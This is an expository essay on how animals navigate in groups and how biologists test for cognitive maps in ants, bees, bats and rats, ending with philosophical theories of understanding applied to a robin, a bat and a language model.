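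Bats seen feeding together might have found the same food independently. Egert-Berg and colleagues therefore compared five species. Two hunt food that moves unpredictably, such as insect swarms or fish near the sea surface, and the other three return to the same trees, cacti or hunting grounds night after night. If bats gather to search, only the species with unpredictable food should do so, and the recordings showed this pattern. Fish-eating bats on their way to feed had another of their species close by in 6.5% of recordings, compared with 1.6% in a simulation of bats flying independently. The microphones picked up other bats only within about 12 metres, so many more were probably close enough for the bats to hear.

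The team then played sounds from a loudspeaker. Compared with noise, the calls of a searching bat were about five times as attractive to fish-eating bats, and feeding buzzes were about 15 times as attractive. Greater mouse-eared bats, which hunt beetles and crickets in dependable places, ignored all three sounds. Some bats dive-bombed the speakers, according to *Unpredictable food sources drive some bats to cooperatively search for food* (2018).

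A bat that listens to others may still be able to find food without them. *Insectivorous bats form mobile sensory networks* (2022) describes radio-tracking 81 bats over three years. The University of Potsdam's *Networking for food* (2022) reports that in a computer model based on the tracked bats' movements, bats that used their neighbours' calls found prey in 40% less time than bats that ignored them. The benefit was greatest where food was widely scattered. Leibniz-IZW's *Bats depend on conspecifics when hunting above farmland* adds that over forest, where prey is probably more plentiful, the bats did well without eavesdropping.

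In a dense swarm, however, other bats' calls are mostly a nuisance, because they can drown out the echoes a bat uses to avoid hitting its neighbours. *Onboard recordings reveal how bats maneuver under severe acoustic interference* (Goldshtein, Mazar and colleagues, 2025) studies about 2,000 greater mouse-tailed bats that leave a small cave within a minute. The paper's model suggests that at the exit a bat loses 94% of the echoes from neighbours within about three metres, but only 63% of those from its nearest neighbours, within a metre. Each neighbour also returns several echoes in succession, so the bat can miss some and still detect that neighbour. The swarm soon spreads out, and the model predicts only about 1.2 collisions per bat in the first 1.3 kilometres. A bat in a swarm therefore has to track its neighbours' positions, whether or not it knows where they are going.

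### Averaging independent errors

A group can find its way better than any of its members. Suppose that every bird in a flock judges the direction of its goal with a typical error of 40°, some too far left and others too far right. If the flock flies in the average direction, most of the errors cancel. For independent errors the variances add, so the sum of N errors, each with variance σ², has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The typical error of the average is therefore

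σ / √N

For 16 birds this is 40° / √16 = 10°. Biologists call this the "many wrongs" principle. The same arithmetic explains why the average of 787 people's guesses at the weight of an ox, reported in 1907, came very close to the true weight. According to *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture*, researchers first applied the idea to birds and fish in the 1960s.

*Accuracy, rationality and specialization in a generalized model of collective navigation* lists two strong assumptions of the simplest model, that individual estimates are unbiased and that the group combines them perfectly. The errors must also be independent. If a crosswind or a misleading landmark throws every bird off by the same 15°, averaging doesn't remove that error. The 16 birds will typically be off by √(10² + 15²), or about 18°, and a flock of a thousand will still be off by about 15°.

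A flock's average heading can be accurate even when its individual birds' headings are not. Binhi (2017), in *Restrictions on the dynamic growth of navigation accuracy in groups of animals*, models a bird that steers partly by its own compass and partly by the flock's heading, with random disturbances to both. As the flock grows, its average heading keeps getting more accurate, but each bird's error levels off because the bird follows the average imperfectly. In one example, the flock's pull is 100 times as strong as the compass's, and each bird's error levels off at about a tenth of a lone bird's. Flocks much larger than 100 reduce that error little further.

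The evidence from real animals is mixed. *The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds* found that larger flocks were better oriented, but the correlation between flock size and error was only −0.067 in a sample of 13,577. The study measured error from the whole migrating population's average direction, so it could not have detected a mistake that all the birds shared. *Collective Decision-Making in Homing Pigeons* found that larger flocks took longer to choose a direction and chose no better. *Wayfinding as a Social Activity* describes an experiment in which people tried to walk to hidden targets in a circular arena, alone or in groups of two to ten. Keeping together improved their accuracy only at certain group sizes.

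### Informed leaders and collective sensing

Averaging requires most members to have some idea of the way. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues showed with a computer simulation that a group can find its way when far fewer members know it. Their simulated animals kept a minimum distance from one another, and otherwise moved towards their neighbours and lined up with them. A few also had a preferred direction, which they balanced against staying with the group. These few could steer the rest, and the larger the group, the smaller the proportion of informed animals it needed.

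The simulated leaders sent no signals, and the followers had no way to recognise them. The informed animals had no information about whether they were in a majority, or even whether any others were informed. An informed animal that veers slightly towards its goal pulls its neighbours with it, and they pull their own neighbours. The model doesn't establish whether real flocks work this way, but it shows that followers need no information about the destination, or about which animals have it.

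Some groups succeed without any informed members. In *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups* (2013), Berdahl, Torney and colleagues studied golden shiners, small schooling fish that prefer shade. They put between one and 256 fish in a tank and projected a moving pattern of light with a dark centre, along with small dark patches that moved at random. Each fish swam faster where it was bright and slower where it was dark. But without the influence of other fish, a shiner did not necessarily turn towards the dark.

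The school turned for the following reason:

1. The fish on one side of the school enter a darker area and slow down.
2. The fish on the brighter side keep going faster.
3. Because each fish stays close to its neighbours and lines up with them, the fast side swings round the slow side, and the school turns towards the dark.
4. The slower fish also bunch together, and the denser cluster attracts others.

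The school finds the dark because it is wide. A gradient is a difference between places, and a single shiner responds to the light at only one place at a time, while the school covers many. Averaging the fish's headings could not produce this result, since if the individual headings are unrelated to where the dark is, so is their average. National Geographic's *The real wisdom of the crowds* reports that the ability suddenly collapsed in shoals below a certain size. The University of Bristol says the fish don't appear to behave differently in larger groups. The effect of group size may depend on the set-up, since later tests with 16 to 128 shiners found no such effect, perhaps because the larger schools no longer fitted into the dark patch. Rummy-nose tetras, another schooling fish, also find the dark, but a tetra can sense the gradient alone.

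### Where the knowledge lies

An uninformed follower in Couzin's simulation has information about its neighbours but none about the goal. If it understands anything, it understands how to stay with the group. The leader has a preferred direction, so it is like a robin with a compass and an inherited heading. In a flock that averages its members' directions, every bird knows something about the way, but none has worked out the 10° answer by itself.

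Experimenters can tell these cases apart by testing animals alone. A bird from the averaging flock should still fly in roughly the right direction, with its typical error back at 40°. An uninformed follower should have no consistent direction. Like the follower, the lone shiners did not reliably turn the right way, although they changed speed with the light. An isolated animal may also fail because it is frightened or looking for its companions, even if it knows the way. A fair test therefore needs animals that travel willingly alone, or some independent sign that the animal is trying to reach the goal.

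Misleading the group can instead show what guides its members. If an experimenter turned one bird in an averaging flock of 16 by 90°, the average would shift by only about 6°. Turning the only informed bird in a flock of followers would redirect them all. The loudspeaker experiment misled fish-eating bats into flying to a place with no food, which is good evidence that the calls guided them. It doesn't show that they would have found nothing by themselves, and the bats that hunted successfully over forest are a reason to doubt that they would have failed. Even an animal that knows the way may trust a usually reliable companion, so a researcher has to remove the guidance, not just falsify it, to find out whether a follower has knowledge of its own.

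The shiners are the hardest case, because no single fish has the information that the school appears to use. One answer is that the school itself has it, as Chen and colleagues' account of distributed systems allows. Each fish responds only to its own patch of light, but that doesn't rule out this answer, just as we don't conclude that a robin cannot know the way to Africa because no single nerve cell in it does. Couzin (2009) draws a similar parallel with neurons and proposes studying animal groups as part of cognitive science.

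The rival answer is that neither the fish nor the school knows the gradient. A car whose left wheels hit mud swerves left because that side slows down, and nobody thinks the car represents the mud. One reply is that the shiners' speed rule probably evolved because it brings fish into the shade, whereas the car's swerve serves no purpose. That may be enough for a very simple representation, in which the difference in speed across the school stands for the difference in light. But the school doesn't seem to store this information or use it for anything else. A displaced desert ant still has its home vector, but if the light suddenly became uniform, the speed rule alone would leave the school with no record of where the dark had been. The parallel with neurons shows that a group could understand something, but a school of shiners is a weak example of a group that does.

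A ship's crew is a much better example. Hutchins, the anthropologist who compared Western and Micronesian navigation, also studied the team that navigates a US Navy ship near land. Sailors on each side of the ship take the bearings of landmarks, another sailor records them, and a plotter draws them as lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross. The sailor taking a bearing may not know the ship's position, and the plotter may not be able to see the landmark. Unlike the school, the team keeps a record it can use for new purposes, such as planning the next turn. It can also detect some of its own mistakes, because three accurate lines should meet almost at a point. Some philosophers would still say that only the individual sailors understand anything, and the rest is equipment and organisation. On that view, the plotter, who can read the whole chart, understands where the ship is but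 depends on other people for the evidence.

### People who rely on a guide

People are often followers too. A tourist who follows a guide through an old town to the cathedral may be unable to find it again the next day. A tourist who is told the way can remember the directions and use them alone. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates remarks that a man who has never travelled the road to Larissa, but has a correct opinion about it, would guide others there as well as a man who knew it. Socrates says the first man doesn't grasp why his opinion is right, and that grasping this would keep him from giving it up.

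Many philosophers accept that one person can pass knowledge to another by telling them, but some of them deny that understanding can be passed on this way. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that nobody can simply give understanding to someone else, although a good teacher can recreate the conditions in which a student comes to it. This is because understanding involves seeing how things fit together, which each person has to do for herself. A student can memorise "turn left at the mill because the lower road floods" yet have no idea what to do when the mill road is closed.

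Other philosophers reply that this depends on the listener. Suppose a driver who knows the district well hears that the lower road floods at high tide. She can immediately work out when to leave and which other roads will be under water. She has come to understand something by being told it, with almost no further effort. Zagzebski's side can answer that the speaker supplied only a fact, and the driver connected it to what she already knew. But a listener has to do some work even to acquire information, since she must follow the sentence and judge whether to believe it. Passing on understanding then seems to differ from passing on information in how much the listener must contribute.

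This view seems more plausible, and it also applies to animals. *Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre* reports that Egyptian fruit bats learn from the smell of returning roost-mates that a fruit has come into season. They then fly to trees of that kind from memory, without following the bats that brought the smell. A newcomer without that memory could smell the same fruit, but would have to search for the tree or follow another bat to it.

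## How do biologists tell a map from a routine?

A fruit bat that flies to a tree from memory may be using a cognitive map, a representation of how places lie relative to one another that lets it work out new routes between them. Or it may be repeating a routine, such as flying to a water tower, turning left and following a road. On an ordinary night, either would take it to the same tree by the same path. Biologists therefore use four main methods to put animals in situations where a map and a routine should lead to different behaviour.

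| Test | What the researcher does | What success rules out | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shortcut | Teaches the animal two places, then checks whether it travels between them by a direct path it has never used | Repeating a learned route | Path integration, or heading for a familiar landmark seen from a new angle |
| Detour | Blocks the usual path | A fixed sequence of movements | Path integration, which keeps track of home on the way round, or a goal that stays in view |
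| Displacement | Carries the animal to a new starting point, often in a dark box | Path integration alone, because the animal did not make the journey itself | A landmark, smell or view that leads towards the goal |
| Conflicting cues | Makes two sources of information point in different directions | Dependence on the cue that the animal ignores | Any method that uses the cue it follows |

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, describe how a desert ant hurries away from its own nest entrance when a researcher carries it there from its feeding place. It runs in the direction that would have led home from the food, even though it can smell the nest and its nestmates are running in and out. The ant's running estimate of the way home probably overrides everything else until it has walked the distance,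 so this behaviour doesn't show that the ant cannot recognise its nest.

### Tolman's rats and Bennett's objection

The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948, when many of his colleagues explained learning as connections between stimuli and responses. Part of his evidence came from a "sunburst" maze that he and two colleagues had described in 1946. They trained rats to cross a round table and follow a path with several bends to a food box. Then they blocked the path and added a fan of straight paths leading off the table. A rat that had learned only a series of turns would have no reason to prefer the path that led towards the food. Just over a third of the rats chose the path that ended within a few inches of the old entrance to the food box, and no other path drew nearly as many.

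This is weaker evidence than it seems. A lamp stood near the food during both training and the test, so the rats could simply have run towards the light. They had also walked the whole route themselves, so path integration could have given them the direction of the food. Several later attempts to repeat the result found few shortcuts. *Navigating space and the developing mind* concludes that Tolman's finding did not rigorously prove that cognitive maps exist, but credits the idea with inspiring the work that led to the discovery of place cells, neurons first found in rats that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

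Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that a new shortcut is evidence of a map only if the researcher has excluded three simpler explanations: that the animal has travelled the path before, that it is using path integration, and that it has recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle and moved towards it. He surveyed the claims of cognitive maps in insects, birds, rodents and primates and found none that excluded all three.

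Honeybees were one of his main examples. In 1986, James Gould reported that bees trained to visit two feeding sites could fly straight from one to the other. Other groups either failed to repeat the result or succeeded only when prominent landmarks near one site were visible from the other. In those cases, a bee could have flown towards the landmarks and found the food in its usual way once it was close.

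Bennett found no experiment showing that people pass his test either. When researchers lead blindfolded volunteers along two sides of a triangle and ask them to walk back to the start, the volunteers can do it by path integration alone. Bennett concluded that researchers should stop using the term "cognitive map" because it had so many meanings and was so hard to test. He did not conclude that people get about without maps. His standard is useful for checking particular experiments, but if no experiment had shown humans meeting it by 1996, an animal's failure to meet it was not evidence that the animal differed from us.

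### A shortcut without a map

Voegeli and colleagues show that Bennett's second alternative is a real possibility. They trained desert ants in Tunisia to visit two feeders, A and B, which were 4.5 and 5.7 metres from the nest in directions 45° apart. The ants walked in channels whose walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. When an ant returned to A and found no food, the researchers let it into a new channel that ran past A and, in one direction, towards B. The ant had never walked between the two feeders.

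Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side, and their searches spread towards B's position. Ants that knew only feeder A searched equally on both sides. Earlier work had measured how much the strip of sky distorted the ants' compass readings, so the team could calculate where each ant should have believed B to be. The searches peaked closer to those mistaken positions than to the real one, a pattern that a smell from B could not have produced.

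An ant can take such a shortcut if it remembers B's distance and direction from the nest. Suppose A is directly north of the nest and B lies to the right. In metres east and north of the nest, A is at (0, 4.5) and B is at about (4.0, 4.0). At A, the ant has a running estimate of its own position. If it moves until that estimate matches the position it has stored for B, it will travel 4.0 metres east and 0.5 metres south, a straight-line distance of about 4 metres. It doesn't need a separate record of where B is relative to A.

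Voegeli and colleagues hesitate to call this even a "vector map", because there is no sign yet that ants attach these coordinates to the places themselves. They propose a further test in which a researcher carries an ant from the nest to A, where it can recognise the surroundings but has no running estimate to use. If the ant headed for B, it would have to know where A was. They mention that preliminary experiments of this kind with desert ants gave negative results.

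### The honeybee dispute

Displaced honeybees do better. In 2005, Randolf Menzel's group in Berlin published experiments that tracked individual bees with harmonic radar, which detects a small transponder attached to the insect. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes how the researchers caught bees leaving a feeder, moved them in a dark box to another part of the area they knew, and released them. At first, each bee flew in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. After searching for a while, it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. Neither was visible from where the straight flight began.

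The main rival explanation was that a bee stores a separate home vector for each landmark. In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) built an artificial neural network that navigates in roughly this way, with independent memories and no central map. A lost bee that recognised two landmarks could average their vectors. If one vector led 200 metres north and the other 200 metres east, the bee would fly about 141 metres north-east.

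Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. The stored vectors are compass directions, which bees work out from the sun and the time of day, so a bee whose internal clock is wrong should misread every vector it has stored. The researchers anaesthetised bees for six hours, which slows or stops the clock, and released them on flat, open ground. These bees set off on an average heading of 24°, whereas untreated bees flew at 322°, so the treatment had shifted their heading by about 60°. But once the treated bees had discovered their mistake, they found the hive about as well as the others. Of the 24 treated bees, 19 got home, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated ones, and the treated bees that returned took about as long as the untreated bees that did.

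The samples are small, so the team's statistical analysis could barely distinguish no effect on homing from an effect that cut the success rate by up to 20%. But the stored-vector hypothesis predicted that many of the treated bees would get lost, and that clearly did not happen.

Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, argue that the bees may not have used a map, because insects can also steer by matching views. A bee that has memorised the scene on the way to the hive can turn until what it sees best fits the memory, then fly that way. This requires neither the sun nor a map. They reconstructed the skyline at the site and calculated that, from two of the release points, the best match lay close to the direction of the hive. They also suggest that the anaesthetic wiped out the bees' running home vector rather than shifting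 their clocks, since at least 8 of the 24 treated bees first flew towards the feeder they knew.

Their reconstruction is less damaging than it first appears, because both release points belonged to a second experiment beside a row of bushes. In the open-ground experiment, according to Cheeseman's team, the skyline was too low for a bee to see. The team replied to the letter that bees rely much more on ground features, such as irrigation channels seen from above. But a bee could also match a remembered view of the ground, so this reply doesn't rule out view-matching. The fairest reading of the result seems to be that of Fred Dyer, a bee researcher who signed the letter. He had earlier told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence against vectors tied to the sun, but that it had not convinced him that bees have a map.

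Later studies use the waggle dance, which a returning bee performs to show others in the hive the distance and direction of food. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* (Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that displaced bees on their way to a site they had learned about from a dance. The bees first flew part of the indicated vector from the wrong starting point, then turned towards the actual site. This result is harder to explain by view matching, because a bee that has never fed at a site has little reason to have memorised views leading to it.

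A waggle dance conveys only distance and direction, but *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (Wang, Mach and colleagues, 2025) reports that bees recruited by a dance also expect to see particular landscape features on the way. When released in different places, the bees adjusted their flights to fit the expected landscape, guided partly by long structures on the ground. They must have supplied that landscape from their own memories. The evidence for something like a map in bees is better than it was in 2014, but much of it comes from Menzel and his collaborators. Also, a bee that follows a familiar-looking road is using a landmark as well as whatever led it to expect one.

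### Fruit bats tracked from their first flight

Egyptian fruit bats see well and fly many kilometres to feed. In 2011, a team in Israel reported moving some of them 44 kilometres south of their usual range. The bats flew directly to their cave or to a favourite fruit tree. They had not flown the outward journey, so they could not have found the way by path integration, and the trees were too far away to see or smell. Bats released 84 kilometres away at the bottom of a deep crater were disoriented at first, while those released on its rim headed straight home. This suggests they found their position from distant landmarks such as hills.

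Two studies published together in 2020 looked at what the bats do when nobody moves them. Sivan Toledo and colleagues tracked 172 wild bats in the Hula Valley for 3,449 bat-nights over four years, collecting more than 18 million position fixes, and mapped the valley's fruit trees. The bats made long, straight flights to particular trees, often took shortcuts between them, and seldom searched at random. The team also moved some bats to new starting points, and used simulations and analyses of the tracks to argue against explanations that need no map.

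A track that looks new may be one the bat flew before researchers tagged it, which is the first of Bennett's alternatives. Lee Harten and colleagues dealt with this by tracking 22 young bats continuously from their first flight outdoors, so they knew everywhere each bat had been. The bats still took direct paths they had never flown before.

Together, these studies answer Bennett better than any earlier work on wild animals. They are weakest at ruling out his third alternative, because a bat flying high over open country can see a long way. Flying towards a landmark doesn't explain how a bat reaches a tree with no landmark beside it. View matching might, if remembered views remain useful over tens of kilometres, though nobody seems to have shown that they do. The same question applies to echoes, since some pipistrelles found their way home blindfolded.

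### Animals with several methods at once

Researchers have claimed maps for chimpanzees, honeybees, sea turtles, pigeons, bats, fish, frogs and humans, according to a history of the dispute by Dhein (2023). Such claims invite a yes-or-no answer. Jeffery and colleagues, one of whom is Menzel, propose instead to think of navigation as a toolbox with four levels:

1. Direct responses to the senses, such as following a smell to its source.
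2. Separate pieces of spatial information, such as a compass direction, a distance travelled or a recognised landmark.
3. Combinations that give a position, including vectors, some routes and maps.
4. Symbols, such as signposts, spoken directions and printed maps.

An animal can navigate at several levels on the same journey, and the higher levels can influence the lower ones. Jeffery and colleagues give homing pigeons as an example. A pigeon with a damaged hippocampus, the part of the brain where researchers found place cells in rats, can still recognise a familiar landscape, but uses it only as a reminder of which compass direction to fly in. An intact pigeon can steer by the landmarks themselves and correct its course as it goes. In good conditions, both birds might get home.

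The same animal can seem to use a map in one test and a routine in a later one. In 1996, Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats in a cross-shaped maze, always starting them from the same arm, so that the food was, say, to the left. They then started the rats from the opposite arm. After eight days of training, most rats went to where the food had been, which now meant turning right. After 16 days, most turned left, as they had in training. The later test alone seems to show that the rats had only a routine. But when the researchers temporarily silenced the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, rats with 16 days of training again went to where the food had been. They still knew the location, but the habit had overridden that knowledge. People do something similar when they mean to drive to the shops but take their usual route to work.

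Some cases also fall between having a map and having none. Jeffery and colleagues say that most researchers expect a map, at a minimum, to place several locations in one coordinate system, so that the animal can work out a path between any two points. A vector map could link several places without covering the space between them. A cognitive graph records which places connect, with some local distances, much as the London Underground diagram shows which stations are adjacent but distorts the distances between them. Menzel's position seems to have moved in this direction. The 2014 paper claimed a metric map with coordinates, whereas *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* describes a network of linked remembered locations and calls that a cognitive map.

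It isn't certain whether people use a map or a graph. Jeffery and colleagues present the graph as an alternative to the map, and think that whether people form a map probably depends on the person and the surroundings. Wang and Spelke (2002), in *Human spatial representation*, go further. They argue that people navigate, as ants do, mainly by temporary representations centred on their own bodies, and that people own paper maps and wrongly assume they have something similar in their heads. If that is even partly right, a biologist who asks whether a bee has "a map like ours" is comparing the bee more with a printed map than with a person.

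### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

The *Sphex* wasp has long been a favourite example, among philosophers and cognitive scientists, of a routine that looks intelligent. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to inspect the burrow. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved the cricket 40 times and that the wasp had inspected the burrow again every time. A century later, Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example of mindless behaviour.

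In 2013, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its sources and found that the evidence had always been mixed. Fabre had also tried the experiment on wasps from another colony, and after two or three repetitions they took the cricket straight down. Later observers also saw some wasps break off the cycle. The popular version left these wasps out. Even the wasps that kept repeating themselves showed inflexibility in only one task. In the 1930s, Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pine cones round the nest of another digger wasp and moved the ring aside while she was away. When she returned, she looked for her nest in the middle of the ring, so she had learned the arrangement of objects around the nest.

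### Morgan's canon

Much of this scepticism rests on a principle that the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did. Morgan's terrier, Tony, opened the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him discover the trick by accident while pushing his head through the railings, and then slowly get better at it. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn might have thought that he understood latches.

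The canon guards against a real temptation, but it doesn't define "higher". Morgan meant higher on a scale of mental evolution, and biologists no longer rank animals or their abilities on a single scale. Many researchers therefore replace "lower" with "simpler", which is no clearer. If a bee knows 20 feeding sites, storing a direct route for every pair would take 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 entries, while a map needs only 20 positions. The map is simpler to store, but the bee must calculate a route each time it uses the map. Cruse and Wehner's network has no map, but it has a bank of landmark memories, a motivation system and inhibitory connections that control which memory is active. It is hard to say how this is simpler than a map, except that biologists already have evidence for many of its parts.

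That exception is a good argument, but it concerns evidence, not simplicity. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick proposes that researchers drop Morgan's canon, favour whichever explanation the evidence supports, and stay undecided when it supports neither. For the 2014 bee experiment, this would mean accepting that the results fit both a map and view matching. Under the canon, researchers would instead choose view matching by default, and a reader could easily mistake that choice for a finding about bees. A defender of the canon can reply that people are so quick to see minds like their own that a bias the other way is useful. But "no map" is then a precaution, and it can't be used as a premise for arguing that bees don't understand where they are.

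### What success in a test shows

An animal that reaches its goal from a new starting point, by a path it has never taken and with no beacon to follow, can use information about the relations between places in ways that its past journeys did not dictate. Both sides in the bee dispute could accept this description, which falls short of attributing a humanlike map to the animal. It leaves open whether the animal represents the whole area in one layout, whether its distances are accurate, and whether it can think about a place when it isn't trying to go there. *Animal navigation without mental representation* also questions what kind of representation a cognitive map is meant to be.

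Even so, these tests mark a difference that the comparison with a posted letter hides. Some animals can correct their course after being moved, which a letter can't do. When Perdeck moved starlings to Switzerland, the adults corrected their course but the young birds didn't. This flexibility also comes in degrees. A desert ant can go directly from one feeder to another, but apparently only if it has walked to the first one itself, whereas a fruit bat carried 44 kilometres in the dark can still fly to its tree.

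## What do theories of understanding require?

A fruit bat can fly to its tree from an unfamiliar starting point. Whether it understands where the tree is depends on what understanding is. Chen and colleagues sort the philosophical answers into two main kinds. Model-based accounts define understanding by what a system has inside it, such as a representation of how places relate to one another, while ability-based accounts define it by what the system can do. Either kind can also require that the system have a certain history or have conscious experience.

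What counts as evidence of understanding depends on the theory of understanding one accepts. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists who disagree about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One points to its internal representations, another to its test results, another to its training, and the last to whether it can feel anxious. They could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about whether it understands, because a high test score might be part of what understanding is or only evidence of something else.

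The accounts also differ on three simple cases. One is a robin on its first migration, which has a magnetic compass and an inherited heading. What it would have to understand is the way to its winter quarters. Another is a bat that can find insects only by flying towards other bats' feeding buzzes, although real bats can probably do more. The last is a language model that learned about a city entirely from text and gives a tourist walking directions from the station to the cathedral.

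### Inner models

Philosophers often begin with the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. Stephen Grimm, one of Chen's co-authors, argued in 2014 that understanding is knowledge of causes, but that it takes more than accepting a true sentence about them. Someone who understands a canal lock grasps how its parts depend on one another, so she can predict that opening the lower sluices will bring the boat down and that painting the gates will make no difference. A passenger who has only heard that the water lifts the boat believes something true but may be unable to predict either result.

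A common objection to model-based accounts is that a system could have the right representation without ever using it. We would hesitate to say that a man understood Newton's law of gravitation if he constantly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that his brain encoded the law. Defenders can reply by requiring the representation to guide behaviour. Chen and colleagues quote a definition of a world model, from Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, that includes this condition. But guiding behaviour is partly a matter of ability, so the account is no longer only about internal representations. Grimm's account also combines representation and ability, since anticipating changes is something a person does.

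The young robin represents a direction, but not how the direction of its goal depends on the robin's own position. On Grimm's account, the robin therefore understands very little about its route, and an adult reed warbler that corrects its heading has a better claim to understanding its own. The bat may represent where its neighbours are, but it has no model of where insects are likely to be.

The language model's case depends on whether its directions come from an internal representation of the streets. Good answers alone can't establish this, since the system trained on taxi journeys predicted routes well even though its street map was impossible. The representation would only have to preserve the relations between places, which it could do in a format that no person uses.

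### Abilities

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who watches another person write the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly realises that he can go on. He might have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, recognised the series, or just written 41 without any particular thought. Wittgenstein denies that any of these mental events is the understanding, because the formula could occur to somebody who had no idea how to use it. The surrounding circumstances, such as having learned algebra and used formulas like this before, justify the man in saying that he understands. The example also shows that a human can reach the same next number by four different internal routes.

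The philosopher Alison Hills requires more. In her 2016 article *Understanding Why*, she argued that a person who understands why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusions in that case and similar ones. Suppose a ferry stops at low tide because the channel is too shallow. Someone who understands this can tell a stranger why it stopped and work out that a boat with a deeper hull would have to stop sooner.

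The purest ability-based account comes from computer science. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define a domain by a set of questions, with a probability of each question coming up and a score between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the domain if it meets two conditions:

1. Its average score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7.
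2. Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very low limit, such as 0.001.

The system may sometimes answer "I don't know", which scores well on an unsolved problem and badly on 1 + 1. Leyton-Brown and Shoham deliberately ignore what goes on inside the system, following the pragmatist principle that two concepts with the same practical consequences are the same concept.

Checking the second condition takes many questions. If a system gives ridiculous answers at a rate r, its chance of answering n random questions without giving one is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.001, a tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3,000 questions without a single ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking for explanations as well, because a good explanation in effect answers many similar questions. They judged that the language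 models of 2024 met their standard only in very narrow domains, such as naming capital cities.

The definition assumes a system that answers questions, but it adapts well to a bird if the place where an experimenter releases the bird is treated as the question and the bird's heading as the answer. Flying out over the Atlantic would be a ridiculous answer, and having no consistent direction would be something like "I don't know". A young robin passes if all the release points are on its normal route, but it probably fails if they can be anywhere in Europe. Whether the robin understands the way therefore depends on how many starting points "the way" includes.

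Any finite set of results is consistent with more than one ability. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add two and correctly continues the series up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012. Everything he wrote before 1000 fits both the ordinary rule and his odd one. Chen and colleagues raise the same problem about the program that computes how far objects fall. If it does well on objects in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general or only those in a vacuum. Researchers often look inside a system to decide such questions, and so seem to concede that its internal workings are what matter.

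An ability theorist needn't concede this. A doctor can examine a patient's muscles to judge how much he could lift, but the patient's strength is still his ability to lift things, not the condition of his muscles. Similarly, a system's internal workings can be evidence of how it would perform in untested cases. This seems a good answer, although it leaves open whether every process that produced the right abilities would be enough for understanding, including a large enough lookup table.

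The robin can "go on" in Wittgenstein's sense along its normal route, and the bat can find insects for as long as other bats are hunting. Neither comes close to meeting Hills's conditions, because neither can follow or give an explanation. The language model can do both, and it may also be able to adapt its directions if the tourist says a bridge is closed. Hills wrote about people understanding why things are so, and it would be unfair to treat her account as a theory of navigation. But anyone who applied it to all three cases would rank the language model, which has never been anywhere, above the robin, which completes its journey.

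### Compression and systematic understanding

Some accounts require both an inner model and an ability. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, for example, treats understanding as a kind of compression. On his view, roughly, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a more compact and accurate representation.

Freeborn makes compression precise. Let L(D) be the length of a full list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever corrections the data still need once the hypothesis is given. The hypothesis compresses the data if

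L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Suppose an astronomer has 1,000 sightings of a planet, and each takes 40 bits to record, for a total of 40,000 bits. If an elliptical orbit takes 500 bits to describe and each sighting then needs a 5-bit correction, the total falls to 5,500 bits. Another 1,000 sightings would add 40,000 bits to the list but only 5,000 to the compressed version. A system that only memorises is like the list, because what it stores grows in proportion to the number of cases it is given.

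Compression isn't sufficient in Freeborn's view, since a system can compress its data by exploiting an accident. An image classifier might learn that cows appear on grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. He therefore defines "systematic understanding" with four conditions, which he means to apply to people, machines and organisations alike. A system systematically understands a property of a target to the extent that:

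1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
4. The system itself can use the model to work out, at least approximately, facts about the property.

In a robin, the links would include whatever organ detects the magnetic field. In an AI system, they include the fixed routines that convert data into the network's inputs and convert its outputs into predictions, so the whole system, not just the trained network, may be what understands. The fourth condition excludes a network that never uses the accurate map researchers could extract from it.

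To check for memorisation, Freeborn proposes changing features of a situation that should make no difference and seeing whether the system's prediction stays about the same. A language model that understands a route shouldn't send a tourist a different way because he misspells "cathedral". Freeborn presents this as a necessary condition. It isn't sufficient, since a machine that told everyone to turn left would pass. A tester also has to change features that do matter, such as which side of the river the tourist starts from.

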